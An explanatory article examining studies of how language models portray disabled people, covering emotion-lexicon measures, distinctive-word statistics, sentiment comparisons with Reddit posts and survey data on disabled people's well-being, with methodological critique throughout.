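4. For each language model, run a joint permutation test on all eight emotions. Then test the emotions separately, using Holm's correction for the main comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg for the others.
5. Report every gap in percentage points with its 95% interval and Cohen's *d*, including the gaps that were not significant. Give the number of activities and the intraclass correlation too.
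6. Claim that an emotion does not differ only if the 90% interval lies within the limits set in step 1.

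## The differences found, and the words behind them

In all three models that Bombieri and colleagues tested, the disabled condition, where the prompt named a disability, had a higher share of sadness words than the generic condition and lower shares of joy and anticipation words. The differences for the other five emotions varied by model. In the table, "higher" and "lower" describe the disabled condition relative to the generic one, and a dash marks a difference that was not significant.

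| Emotion | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mixtral 8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sadness | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Anger | Higher | Higher | – |
| Fear | Higher | – | Higher |
| Disgust | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Joy | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Anticipation | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Surprise | – | Lower | Lower |
| Trust | Higher | Higher | – |

Of the 20 significant differences, 17 make the disabled condition look more negative or less positive. The exceptions are the lower disgust in Gemini's posts and the higher trust in Gemini's and GPT-4o-mini's. This count treats anticipation and surprise as positive emotions, as Bombieri and colleagues do. Without those two emotions, 12 of the remaining 15 differences are in the same direction, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that choice.

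Bombieri and colleagues show the sizes of the gaps only in charts, and they describe the overall emotional distributions as broadly similar. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction of the gaps than of their size, subject to the doubts about significance raised earlier.

A single change of subject could also produce many of the differences in the table. If a model replaces a paragraph about a hike with one about inaccessible buildings, the post loses words for joy and anticipation, and the shares of the remaining emotions, including trust, rise. We need to know which words differ to tell whether this happened.

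The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and Bombieri and colleagues warn that the results may change as companies update their models. In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (2025), Bombieri and Rospocher had several models, including the newer Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, fill in demographic questionnaires as disabled people. The invented respondents tended to have less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. Negative associations therefore seem to persist in newer models, although a questionnaire doesn't measure the tone of a post. Some of the answers may also be realistic, since disabled people do have lower incomes on average.

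### How to find distinctive words

Bombieri and colleagues looked for distinctive words with a method from *Fightin' Words*, a 2008 paper by the political scientists Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn. The method was originally meant to find the words that distinguish the speeches of rival parties.

Simpler methods have opposite faults. Subtracting a word's frequency in one set of texts from its frequency in the other favours very common words such as "the", because even small relative changes in their frequency are large in absolute terms. Dividing one frequency by the other favours very rare words, because a word that appears four times in one set and never in the other has an infinite ratio.

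The *Fightin' Words* method compares odds, then takes account of how much evidence there is for each word. Suppose a word appears *a* times among the *A* words of the first set and *b* times among the *B* words of the second. The difference in log-odds is

δ = ln[(*a* + α) / (*A* + α₀ − *a* − α)] − ln[(*b* + α) / (*B* + α₀ − *b* − α)]

Here α is the word's prior, a number of imaginary appearances that the researcher adds to both sets, and α₀ is the sum of the priors for all words. Researchers often set each word's prior in proportion to its frequency in a larger collection of texts. The prior reduces the measured difference between the two sets, especially for rare words. It also prevents the formula from taking the logarithm of zero.

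Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

z = δ / √[1/(*a* + α) + 1/(*b* + α)]

In a hypothetical example, the disabled posts contain 250,000 words and the generic posts 200,000, roughly the sizes of the real sets. "Proud" appears 200 times in the disabled posts and 100 times in the generic ones, while "eagle" appears 4 times, all in the generic posts. The prior adds 15,000 imaginary words to each set, in proportion to each word's frequency in the two sets combined. That gives "proud" a prior count of 10 and "eagle" a prior count of 0.13.

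| Word | Disabled posts | Generic posts | δ | Standard error | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "proud" | 200 | 100 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 3.7 |
| "eagle" | 0 | 4 | −3.64 | 2.78 | −1.3 |

The difference in odds is much larger for "eagle", but four appearances are weak evidence. Only the z-score for "proud" passes the usual threshold of 1.96, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. The z-score combines the size of a difference with the amount of evidence for it, so a word with a score of 8 doesn't necessarily have twice the difference of a word with a score of 4.

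The scores also depend on the choice of prior. If the prior were ten times as large, the score for "proud" would fall from 3.7 to 3.0. Bombieri and colleagues don't state which prior they used, and many of their words score between 2 and 2.5, so a different prior could remove some of them.

The study also applied the 1.96 threshold to every word without correcting for multiple tests. With 5,000 different words and no real differences, about 250 could pass by chance. A Bonferroni correction would require a score of about 4.4. "Inclusion" (9.25), "proud" (5.94) and "struggle" (4.72) would still pass, but "victory" (3.03), "festival" (2.32) and "career" (2.32) would not. Even the high scores are somewhat inflated, because the method counts each use of a word as independent evidence, and a single story about sourdough may use "sourdough" many times.

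### Two vocabularies

After finding the distinctive words, Bombieri and colleagues kept only those that EmoLex links to emotion, which left 78 for the disabled condition and 106 for the generic one. Their appendix also has the unfiltered lists, which are more informative because many words that describe a person's life have no emotion tag. The following table includes words from both the filtered and unfiltered lists, with their z-scores.

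| Subject | More typical of disabled personas | More typical of generic personas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access and advocacy | accessibility 11.5, inclusion 9.3, accessible 6.7, barriers 5.5, advocate 4.1 | – |
| Difficulty | challenges 7.5, struggle 4.7, frustration 3.4, isolation 2.1 | chaos 3.2, anxious 2.9, terrible 2.0 |
| Pride and achievement | proud 5.9, strength 3.2, victory 3.0, resilience 2.2 | success 2.5, accomplishment 2.3 |
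| Inspiration and growth | encourage 3.3 | growth 4.8, inspiration 4.7, inspire 4.2 |
| Work | – | profession 3.7, work 3.7, productivity 3.4, career 2.3 |
| Leisure | Lego 2.5, audiobook 2.2 | hiking 8.6, photography 7.0, sunset 4.7, adventure 3.2 |
| Food | – | sourdough 6.7, delicious 4.3, dinner 2.9 |
| Family | family 2.1 | parent 3.6, parenthood 2.7 |
| Public affairs | rights 3.2 | AI 4.4, climate 3.1, political 2.3 |

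The generic personas' posts cover a broader range of topics, including hiking, baking, raising children and opinions about the climate. The disabled personas' posts are mostly about disability, although five of the six activities in their prompts had nothing to do with it. For example, both sets of prompts included a request to comment on the day's events, but words about AI, climate and politics are more typical of the generic posts.

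Bombieri and colleagues' word lists, sample posts and abstract all support the finding that the generic posts use more words about work and leisure than the posts written as disabled people. In two places, evidently by mistake, they state the reverse. They write that the generic posts use fewer words about these subjects, and later that the models discuss work and everyday pleasures more when playing disabled people.

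The evidence is stronger for leisure than for work. "Hiking" has one of the highest scores in the generic list, whereas "career" only just passes the threshold. The paper's "Work and Career" heading also makes the theme look stronger than it is. GPT-4o-mini sorted the words into themes, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand, but the three highest-scoring words under this heading, "wait", "status" and "relevant", are not about jobs.

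Some of the career words may come from template blanks. "Insert" (8.2) and "eg" (8.3) are among the most distinctive words in the generic posts, and the list also contains "hobbyinterest", which looks like "[hobby/interest]" after the software removed the punctuation. The models apparently left some details for the user to fill in. If so, a phrase such as "[insert profession]" would count as career vocabulary even though the persona has no stated career. Researchers could check this by searching the released posts for square brackets and repeating the analysis without the posts that contain them.

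"Status" and "related" come from the generic prompt, which asked for "the experiences related to your status". The matching prompt for disabled personas also contained "related", but the models probably repeated it more in the generic condition because "your status", unlike "your disability", gave them nothing definite to write about. The five words that name disabilities also come directly from the prompts, so prompt wording accounts for seven of the 20 highest-scoring emotion-linked words (ten from each condition).

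### Less heroic than expected

Bombieri and colleagues emphasise words such as "strength", "victory" and "determined", which they connect to stories about heroically overcoming disability. According to the scores, however, "accessibility", "inclusion" and "barriers" distinguish the disabled posts much more clearly than "strength" or "resilience" does. The first three words are closer to the social model of disability than to the medical one.

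"Inspire", "inspired", "inspiring" and "inspiration" are all more typical of generic personas than of disabled ones, as are "growth" and "positivity". So the models seem to write in an inspirational style about almost anyone, and naming a disability makes some of that vocabulary less common. This weakens the case that the models use inspirational language especially for disabled people. They may still produce inspiration porn, because the same word can be used differently in different posts. For example, a generic persona may find inspiration in a sunset, while a disabled persona may offer their own life as inspiration.

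The meaning of "victory" depends on context. The unfiltered disabled list also contains "smallvictories", "bed", "dressed", "tasks", "simplest" and "monumental", which suggest posts that celebrate getting out of bed or completing a simple task. That can be a real achievement for a person with severe depression, but in a post by a deaf persona it would be close to what Stella Young objected to, praise for disabled people doing ordinary things. The published lists combine all six disabilities, so readers can't tell which personas had these victories.

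Talk of inclusion can also come from people with intellectual disabilities themselves. In Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026), Nyasha Derera, a Special Olympics athlete from Zimbabwe, says that people with intellectual disabilities have experienced exclusion but that powerful stories of inclusion also deserve attention. The problem with the generated posts seems to be that the personas talk about little besides inclusion.

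### What the words reveal about the emotions

Bombieri and colleagues also calculated which emotions EmoLex associates with the words in the two filtered lists. Negative emotions made up 39.05% of the associations for the disabled list and 20.76% for the generic list. Even in the disabled list, about 61% of the associations were positive. Because the lists leave out the emotional vocabulary that the two conditions share, these figures exaggerate the contrast between whole posts.

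The names of disabilities contribute to the difference. Suppose the disabled list has 100 emotion associations, 39 of them negative, and that "disability", "blindness", "depression", "impairment", "cerebral" and "palsy" each have two negative associations. Removing these six words would leave 27 negative associations out of 88, or 31%. Under these assumptions, the names explain less than half of the difference between 39% and 21%.

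The higher sadness share is the easiest difference to interpret. Apart from the names of disabilities, the list includes "struggle", "sadness", "isolation", "difficult" and "darkness". The models themselves generated these words, which fit the definition of negative framing, at least for the personas without depression.

The extra anger and fear in the disability posts are more ambiguous. "Frustration", "stigma", "staring" and "inaccessible" all distinguish these posts from the comparison posts, and they could describe a hostile environment. A post expressing anger at strangers who stare is less objectionable than one expressing anger at one's own body. Counting which nouns appear near "frustration" would help to separate the two.

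The higher share of trust words in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini output may come largely from advocacy. "Advocate", "guide", "helpful", "understanding" and "communication" are plausible trust words, and "explain" is one according to Zad and colleagues' audit of EmoLex. A persona may call for understanding because others have shown too little of it. The higher share would then reflect a request for trust and would not show that the models portray disabled people as more trusting or more secure. Recalculating the gap without these words would show how much of it they account for.

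The disabled personas' lower anticipation probably has more to do with how the generic personas introduce themselves. The generic personas are often newcomers to social media, and their distinctive words include "newbie", "wait", "excited", "forward" and "eager", which suggest phrases such as "can't wait to connect" and "looking forward to meeting you all". The disabled personas apparently spend more of their introductions explaining the disability. This difference in greetings could produce the lower anticipation scores even if the models don't give disabled people less hopeful futures.

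The generic posts also have a distinctive kind of unhappiness, with "sluggish", "messy", "chaos" and "terrible" appearing alongside "Monday", "laundry" and "deadlines". If Gemini used this joking style more than the other models, that might explain why its disgust share was higher in the generic condition. This is only a guess, because the word lists combine the three models. Disgust words are also rare, so a few repeated expressions could reverse the result.

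The unfiltered lists expose two further counting problems, negation and hashtags, which skew the emotion counts in opposite directions. "Not" is the fifth most distinctive word in the disabled condition, with a score of 10.6. "Doesn't", "isn't", "without" and hashtags such as "youarenotalone" are also more common there. EmoLex ignores negation, so it probably overstates negative emotion more in these posts than in the generic ones. This is direct evidence that the lexicon's errors differ between the two conditions.

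The lexicon also seems to miss some inflected forms. "Struggle" appears in the filtered disabled list, but "struggles", "struggling" and "struggled" appear only in the unfiltered one. So does "frustrating", although "frustration" and "frustrated" passed the filter. If the emotion shares were calculated with the same exact matching, they left out some obvious words for difficulty, which would make the disabled posts look less negative than they are. Reducing every word to its dictionary form before counting would fix this.

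The word lists omit context, which leaves the meaning of some words unclear. The paper's "Nature and Beauty" theme includes "dove", but the generic posts also use "dive" and "diving" unusually often, so "dove" is more likely the past tense of "dive" than the bird. "Intelligence" is listed under personal growth, but "artificial" is also distinctive of the same posts, so the word may refer to artificial intelligence. Anyone using word lists to explain an emotion gap should first read a sample of the sentences.

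### From challenge to acceptance

Word lists also don't capture the order of events in a post. Bombieri and colleagues read the posts and noticed that many by disabled personas moved from challenge, through growth, to acceptance. GPT-4o-mini's blind persona says that the journey has had its challenges, then describes the opportunities it has brought and ends with a wish to educate and inspire. Mixtral's persona with depression first describes days when it is hard to leave the house, then writes about learning about self-care and coming to appreciate "the incredible resilience and strength that exists within the human spirit".

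The generic posts mostly lack this arc. They tend to describe a single day, from morning coffee to dinner, and the persona changes little. These posts aren't about overcoming anything, so they don't need a hardship.

This difference could explain much of the emotion table. A story of acceptance has to describe a difficulty before resolving it, so it uses words for sadness, fear and frustration that a story about a pleasant day doesn't need. It then ends with enough pride and hope for a sentiment program to rate the whole post as positive. The same plot can therefore contain both idealisation and negative framing.

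An emotion share for the whole post doesn't show how the emotion changes from beginning to end. Suppose a post has three parts with equal numbers of emotion words, and sadness accounts for 24%, 9% and 3% of them in turn. The share for the whole post is 12%, and it would still be 12% if the order were reversed and sadness rose towards the end. Calculating the shares separately for the beginning, middle and end would distinguish the two cases and show whether disabled personas end their posts as happily as generic personas do.

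The evidence for the arc is still qualitative. Bombieri and colleagues don't report how many posts follow it or whether several readers identified it independently, and they leave a fuller study of narrative structure to future work. Researchers could mask the disability in a random sample of posts and have people label them without knowing which condition each post came from. The prompts also matter, since asking for experiences related to a disability encourages a life story more than asking for a list of the day's activities does. If the arc also appears in posts about the day's activities, the models are adding it without much encouragement.

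### Tone in answers to practical questions

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tests whether the tone of an answer changes when a question mentions disability. It put pairs of questions to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. One pair consisted of the neutral question "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" and the same question asked "as a person with Speech Impairments".

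GPT-4o helped generate the questions, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones by hand. This left 234 neutral questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. Each had nine disability versions, making 2,106 pairs. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, so the answers varied much less between runs than the social media posts did.

They scored each answer in three ways. VADER measured sentiment, and a classifier called Regard measured whether the text presented people positively, neutrally or negatively. The third score came from another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which judged relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. For a measure on which higher scores are better, a pair counted as a deterioration if

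neutral score − disability score ≥ 0.05 × neutral score

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% lower, averaged over the 21 models.

| Disability in the question | VADER | Regard | Quality judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing | 67% | 61% | 42% |
| Mobility | 62% | 63% | 42% |
| Speech | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 56% | 52% | 36% |
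| Neurological | 55% | 51% | 43% |
| Vision | 52% | 61% | 37% |
| Genetic and developmental | 51% | 54% | 41% |
| Learning | 49% | 59% | 37% |
| Mental health and behavioural | 44% | 47% | 37% |

In Panda and colleagues' study, 67% of the answers about hearing impairments scored at least 5% lower than their neutral partners. A fall in VADER score from 0.98 to 0.93 would be enough to count. The paper describes the responses as over 67% more negative, but the percentage measures how many answers dropped, not how far they dropped.

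The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how many answers improved. If mentioning a disability had no overall effect, many answers would still score lower by chance, though usually fewer than half would fall by the required 5%. The result for hearing is well above that level. The 44% for mental health could mean a small deterioration, no change or an improvement, depending on the other pairs. The researchers also report that average scores fell significantly on all three measures in every model, which is better evidence of a general effect than the percentages.

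The formula can also misclassify answers when the neutral answer has a negative score. If the neutral answer scores −0.80 and the disability answer scores −0.78, the disability answer is slightly better, but the formula counts it as a deterioration. Such cases are probably rare, because helpful advice usually scores as positive. Each neutral answer is also compared with nine disability answers, so one unusually cheerful neutral answer can produce nine apparent drops.

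The cause of the large gap for hearing is unclear. Panda and colleagues suggest that models use more pessimistic language about hearing, but VADER may also have lowered the scores by rating words separately. Answers about deafness often mention "hearing loss", and "loss" is negative on its own. Counting VADER's most influential words in these answers, or replacing "hearing loss" with a neutral term, would help identify the cause.

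The quality scores concern a different kind of bias. Some models gave poor advice, recommending screen readers to deaf people and captions to blind people. Larger models generally gave more accurate answers, but their sentiment and Regard scores did not improve with size. Quality, sentiment and Regard scores did not correlate with one another, so a model's tone does not reliably indicate how useful its advice is.

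### Descriptions of people, patients and athletes

In *Disability Ethics and Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Urbina, Vu and Nguyen (2025) examined how ChatGPT and Gemini describe disabled people. According to Amplitude, they asked the chatbots to describe people, medical patients and athletes, either with a disability or with no stated disability status. A linguistic analysis found significantly fewer favourable qualities and significantly more limitations in the descriptions of disabled people. The difference appeared in all three groups, including athletes, whom one might expect a model to describe in terms of ability.

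Only three of the 120 descriptions with no stated status mentioned a disability. Amplitude gives an expected rate of about 15%, or 18 descriptions. This comparison is a little unfair to the chatbots, because a short description of a real person wouldn't mention every disability either.

### Why the directions agree, and when they don't

These three studies used different texts and measures, yet all found a less favourable tone when the prompt mentioned disability. They also all compared a labelled group with an unlabelled one, which is a weakness because mentioning disability changed the topic as well as the person described. Advice for a traveller with a mobility impairment should discuss stairs and broken lifts, so it may need more negative words than advice for travellers in general.

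The two studies differ on mental health. *AccessEval* found its smallest tone gap there, while one would expect the depression persona to write the saddest posts in Bombieri and colleagues' study. Both could be true, because a model giving advice about mental health tends to be careful and supportive, while a model writing as a person with depression has to describe the symptoms. Panda and colleagues also attribute the smaller gap in *AccessEval* partly to how companies moderate sensitive topics. In addition, the mental health category in *AccessEval* covers much more than depression.

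Other studies found little or no negative shift. When Wu and Ebling had models add a disability to an existing biography, the new versions were about as positive as the originals, sometimes slightly more. When Rizvi and colleagues had models rewrite Reddit sentences as autistic or neurotypical people, the difference in sentiment was negligible. In both cases, the model started with a text that already fixed much of the content. In a successful scientist's biography, for example, the model could add praise for overcoming barriers, but the successful career remained.

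This suggests that much of the negative gap comes from the topics models write about. When the topic is open, text about disabled people has barriers and advocacy in place of hikes and dinners, which lowers joy and raises sadness. When the content is fixed, the disability mostly adds praise or changes very little. The studies don't prove this, because they also used different models, disabilities and measures.

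An experiment could test whether the emotion gap comes from the models' choice of subject. Researchers would give a model the same list of events, such as a delayed train, a good lunch and an argument with a colleague, for a blind persona and a generic one, and ask for a post about the day from each. They would also ask for a post from each persona with no events supplied. If the gap appeared only when no events were supplied, the choice of subject would explain it. If it appeared in both cases, the models would be describing the same events as sadder because the persona was blind.

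## Comparison with what disabled people write about themselves

To find out whether the generated posts resemble what disabled people write, Bombieri and colleagues collected about 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people. The posts the models wrote as disabled personas sounded slightly sadder than those they wrote as generic personas, but far more cheerful than the Reddit posts.

### The Reddit posts

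The posts date from 2024 or earlier and come from r/disability, a general forum, and from five forums for the specific disabilities named in the prompts. Mixtral first filtered the posts, keeping only those in which the writer used the first person and explicitly mentioned their own disability or illness. This was meant to exclude posts by relatives, doctors and scientists. The researchers then drew a random sample, and three people removed the posts that Mixtral had wrongly accepted.

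| Forum | Posts sampled | Posts kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r/disability | 450 | 352 (78%) |
| r/blind | 220 | 165 (75%) |
| r/autism | 220 | 174 (79%) |
| r/depression | 220 | 204 (93%) |
| r/deaf | 220 | 171 (78%) |
| r/cerebralpalsy | 220 | 183 (83%) |

The kept posts add up to 1,249, one fewer than the published total.

The three reviewers first judged independently whether each of the same 50 posts belonged in the collection, and their agreement was very high (Fleiss's kappa = 0.875). Nobody rated the posts' emotions. Nobody could confirm that the people who wrote the posts were disabled, and Bombieri and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some posts may come from bots or from people pretending to be disabled.

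The sorting rule probably affects the emotions too. If a blind user asked r/blind for a soup recipe without mentioning blindness, Mixtral was supposed to reject the post. The collection therefore represents what disabled people write about disability, which is likely to be sadder than what they write in general.

### How the models' posts differ

VADER rated 53.06% of the Reddit posts as negative. Among the posts the models wrote as disabled personas, it rated 99.72% of GPT-4o-mini's and 96.39% of Gemini's as positive, with Mixtral's in between. It rated only one of GPT-4o-mini's 360 posts and 13 of Gemini's as negative. VADER gives more weight to words that follow "but", which may have raised some of the models' scores but is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

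The depression classifier labelled 26.26% of the Reddit posts as moderately depressed and 20.42% as severely depressed, or about 47% in total. These posts came from all six forums. It flagged 16 of the models' 1,080 posts, all from the persona with depression. The classifier may miss depression in the models' more polished prose.

The EmoLex results were similar. The Reddit posts had higher shares of anger, disgust, fear and sadness words than the models' posts, and lower shares of joy, trust, surprise and anticipation words. Among the emotion-linked words that distinguished the Reddit posts, 68.82% of the associations were negative, compared with 18.91% for those that distinguished the models' posts.

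The models' disabled personas mentioned difficulties, but in general terms. "Challenges" (z-score 14.1), "frustration" (5.9) and "overwhelming" (5.5) were more typical of the models than of the Reddit users. The Reddit users made more use of "job" (10.2), "pain" (9.1), "doctor" (6.9) and "money" (6.0), and also used words such as "unemployed" and "afford". The disabled personas mentioned work less often than both the generic personas and the real disabled people.

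### Four groups of posts, one of them missing

The two comparisons are consistent because they have different baselines. Models' text for disabled personas can express more sadness than their text for generic personas and still express much less than disabled people's posts on Reddit.

It is harder to tell whether the models idealise disabled people in particular or write cheerfully about everyone. That requires four groups of posts, and Bombieri and colleagues had three. The following sadness shares are invented.

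| Author | Disabled person | Generic person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 12% | 10% |
| Human | 22% | Not measured |

With all four groups, a researcher could calculate a difference-in-differences, which compares the gap in the models' posts with the gap in people's posts:

difference-in-differences = (model disabled − model generic) − (human disabled − human generic)

If *x* is the missing percentage, the result is (12 − 10) − (22 − *x*), or *x* − 20, so the conclusion depends entirely on *x*.

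| Sadness in generic human posts | Human gap | Model gap | Difference-in-differences | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 10 points | 2 points | −8 points | Models remove more sadness from posts about disabled people |
| 20% | 2 points | 2 points | 0 points | Models remove the same amount from everyone's posts |
| 24% | −2 points | 2 points | +4 points | Models exaggerate how sad disabled people are relative to others |

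Under all three possibilities, the model's disabled personas are sadder than its generic personas and less sad than disabled people on Reddit, which fits both published results. The published data therefore support the claim that the models' posts are more cheerful than these Reddit posts, but not the stronger claim that the models treat disabled people as a special case.

The result can also depend on whether the comparison uses the shares themselves or their logarithms. Suppose sadness shares are 22% in disabled people's own writing and 12% in other people's, and a model halves both, to 11% and 6%. The difference-in-differences is (11 − 6) − (22 − 12), or −5 percentage points, which looks like extra idealisation of disabled people even though the model reduced sadness by the same proportion in both groups. The same calculation with logarithms of the shares gives zero, so researchers should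 report both versions.

Bombieri and colleagues left out the fourth group because people rarely say that they have no disability, which makes posts by non-disabled people hard to find. A random sample from general forums would be a reasonable substitute, even though some of the writers would be disabled. If a fraction *p* of them are disabled and write like other disabled people, the measured gap is (1 − *p*) times the true one. At 15%, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8.5, which is a tolerable error.

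The type of post would have to match, however. A debt advice forum would be a better comparison for r/disability than a forum for sunset photographs. Researchers could also examine the same disabled users' posts in cooking or gaming forums, which would show how much of the sadness in their r/disability posts is due to the forum.

### Models are cheerful about most things

Several studies unrelated to disability have found that models write more positively than people. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared model-written conversations with two collections of human chat. The models' VADER sentiment scores were significantly higher, except that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not differ from people on one of the collections. Newer reasoning models may write less positively than other models, but a single result is weak evidence.

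*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found a similar tendency when models answered questions as particular kinds of people. The personas used words such as "harmony" and "support" more often than real respondents did, and "violence" and "corruption" less often. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023), models' replies to Twitter posts were more positive than the posts. This is weaker evidence, since a considerate person would also reply calmly to an angry post.

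*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) is especially relevant because it used EmoLex. When people revised their own essays, the number of words for each emotion typically changed by less than 5%. Edits by models increased positive words by 37% to 54%, trust words by 17% to 53%, and negative words by 24% to 38%.

An emotion's share of the emotional words in a text can stay almost the same even when a model adds more words for that emotion. Suppose an essay has 20 positive and 10 negative words, and a model increases the positive words by 45% and the negative words by 31%. The negative share falls slightly, from 33% to 31%, although the essay now has about three more negative words.

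The cheerfulness also depends on the task. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) found that joyful articles were more common in model-written news than in human-written news, while angry and sad articles were about equally common in both. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), Gemini's imitations of comments from the forum r/Science contained less joy and more anger than the originals. A general figure for how positive models are therefore can't fill the missing cell.

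Reddit posts are also hard for models to imitate. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) found that models imitated posts from X best and posts from Reddit worst. Differences in emotional tone remained even after the researchers tuned the models' output to resemble human writing. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people mistook model-written Reddit conversations for human ones 39% of the time, but the models struggled with emotionally charged exchanges and personal stories. Posts about living with a disability are often both emotionally charged and personal.

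Rizvi and colleagues' rewriting experiment is the closest existing approximation to the four-group design. Its results suggest that models produce cheerful text about people in general and idealise autistic people almost no more than others, at least when the models start from existing sentences.

### Who writes in a disability forum?

The human baseline has its own bias, because people often turn to these forums when something has gone wrong. The word lists suggest that many users came for help, although Bombieri and colleagues point out that the forums' descriptions invite people to share experiences or make friends rather than vent. "Anyone" (6.6), "wondering" (4.8), "advice" (4.5) and "vent" (2.8) were more typical of the Reddit posts, while "today" (14.7), "name" (14.2), "introduce" (13.4) and "hello" (10.1) were more typical of the models' posts.

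The two sets of texts therefore often had different purposes. The prompts told the models to introduce themselves, and most people try to sound pleasant in introductions. A person asking strangers what to do after losing a job will probably sound unhappy, whether or not they are disabled.

Including r/depression also makes the baseline more negative, but it can't explain the whole difference. About 663 Reddit posts scored as negative. Even if all 204 posts from r/depression were among them, 459 of the remaining 1,045 posts, or 44%, would still be negative. By the same calculation, the depression classifier flagged at least 36% of the posts from the other forums. Both rates are far higher than any found in the models' text.

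*Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) provides a baseline from outside support forums. It had four models answer as people from various groups, then compared their answers with those of actual group members and of outsiders imitating them. When answering as a person with impaired vision, all four models were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' answers on both measures the paper highlights. This supports the claim of misrepresentation, but the study did not measure the eight emotions, so it does not show whether the models were too cheerful.

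### The disability paradox

If forum posts are too gloomy to represent disabled people's lives, surveys might be a better standard. The best-known finding in this area is that many disabled people are more satisfied than outsiders expect. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger attributed a good quality of life to a balance between body, mind and spirit and to harmonious relationships with other people and the environment.

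Later work found similar ratings. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, more than 70% of stroke survivors in an earlier study rated their health as good or excellent, though most had some remaining disability. The disability movement has used such results to argue against the assumption that severe disability makes life not worth living. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a finding that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better. This figure isn't comparable with the 54.3% because "average" is a lower threshold than "good".

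Critics have disputed both the paradox and its explanation. Koch (2000), in *The illusion of paradox*, questioned whether it exists. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* reports Koch's view that social support, money, personal outlook or ways of coping could account for the high ratings. *A Matter of Taste?*, which is about people living with the motor neurone disease ALS and a feeding tube, argues that people answer by naming the good things they still experience rather than weighing good against bad. If so, someone in a great deal of pain could still give a high rating.

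Another objection is that disabled people may use the scale differently, for example by comparing themselves with other patients. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* accepts that this happens but cites research suggesting that it isn't the main reason for the discrepancy. The alternative explanation is that outsiders misjudge life with a disability. When healthy people imagine being disabled, they focus on what would change and underestimate how far people adapt.

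Official statistics from New Zealand and the UK show that disabled people report lower well-being on average than non-disabled people. *Persistent gaps in health and wellbeing for disabled New Zealanders*, from Whaikaha, New Zealand's disability ministry, reports results from the 2024/25 national health survey. The UK figures, from the Office for National Statistics, cover people aged 16 to 64 in the year to June 2019.

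| Measure | Disabled | Non-disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High or very high life satisfaction, New Zealand | 64.3% | 85.2% |
| High or very high psychological distress, New Zealand | 35.5% | 12.2% |
| Lonely most or all of the time, New Zealand | 12.8% | 3.5% |
| Average life satisfaction out of 10, UK | 6.68 | 7.90 |
| Average happiness yesterday out of 10, UK | 6.54 | 7.71 |
| Average anxiety yesterday out of 10, UK | 4.27 | 2.66 |

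The gap has persisted in the UK, where government statistics show that disabled people's average anxiety rose from 4.10 in 2013/14 to 4.48 in 2024/25. These averages also combine disabilities with very different levels of well-being. The ONS found the lowest well-being among people whose main health problem was a mental impairment, a category that includes depression, so any baseline depends on the weight given to r/depression.

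These statistics are compatible with the paradox. Most disabled New Zealanders report high life satisfaction, although an even larger majority of non-disabled people do. The surveys don't establish that disability itself causes the difference, since disabled people are also more likely to be out of work and to struggle to afford a doctor's visit.

The figures also show how easily a forum could become gloomier than its members. In New Zealand, 35.7% of disabled adults did not report high life satisfaction. If they posted twice as often as the other 64.3%, they would write

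(2 × 35.7) / (2 × 35.7 + 64.3) = 53%

of the posts. The similarity to the 53.06% of Reddit posts that VADER rated as negative is a coincidence, because satisfied people write unhappy posts and vice versa. But a modest difference in how often people post could turn a mostly satisfied population into a mostly unhappy forum.

In the surveys, disabled people report more anxiety and less happiness on average than non-disabled people, so it is not obvious that models should portray disabled and non-disabled personas as equally sad. Some of the apparent negative framing may be realistic, and the generated text could even understate the real gap.

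### What should a generated post match?

Even with a perfect human baseline, researchers would still have to decide what generated text should match. One option is the average disabled person's experience. This suits researchers who use model personas in place of survey respondents, since a biased average would give them wrong results. But posts can have the right average and still be unrealistic. For example, 100 posts with a sadness share of 12% each have the same average as 50 posts at 2% and 50 at 22%.

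Bombieri and colleagues argue that AI systems should represent the full spectrum of emotions, including difficult ones. Researchers would test this by comparing how widely posts vary, for instance by counting how many exceed a certain level of sadness. The models do badly by this standard, even if the Reddit posts exaggerate unhappiness. More than a third of disabled adults in New Zealand report high distress, but almost none of the generated posts sound distressed.

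Emotional range is measured across many posts, though, and a user who asks for one post by a blind person sees only one. If that post is bleak, it may reinforce the view that blindness is tragic.

Bombieri and colleagues also criticise current debiasing methods for treating people as members of a category. They argue that a model can represent a person respectfully only if it has information about that person's experience and reflects it. This makes sense when a disabled user wants help with their own post, because the user can explain what happened and how they feel about it. It gives no guidance when the prompt describes someone only as "a person with blindness", because there is no particular individual whose experience the model could reflect. The existing experiment can therefore test averages and ranges, but not whether a model would adapt to a particular person.

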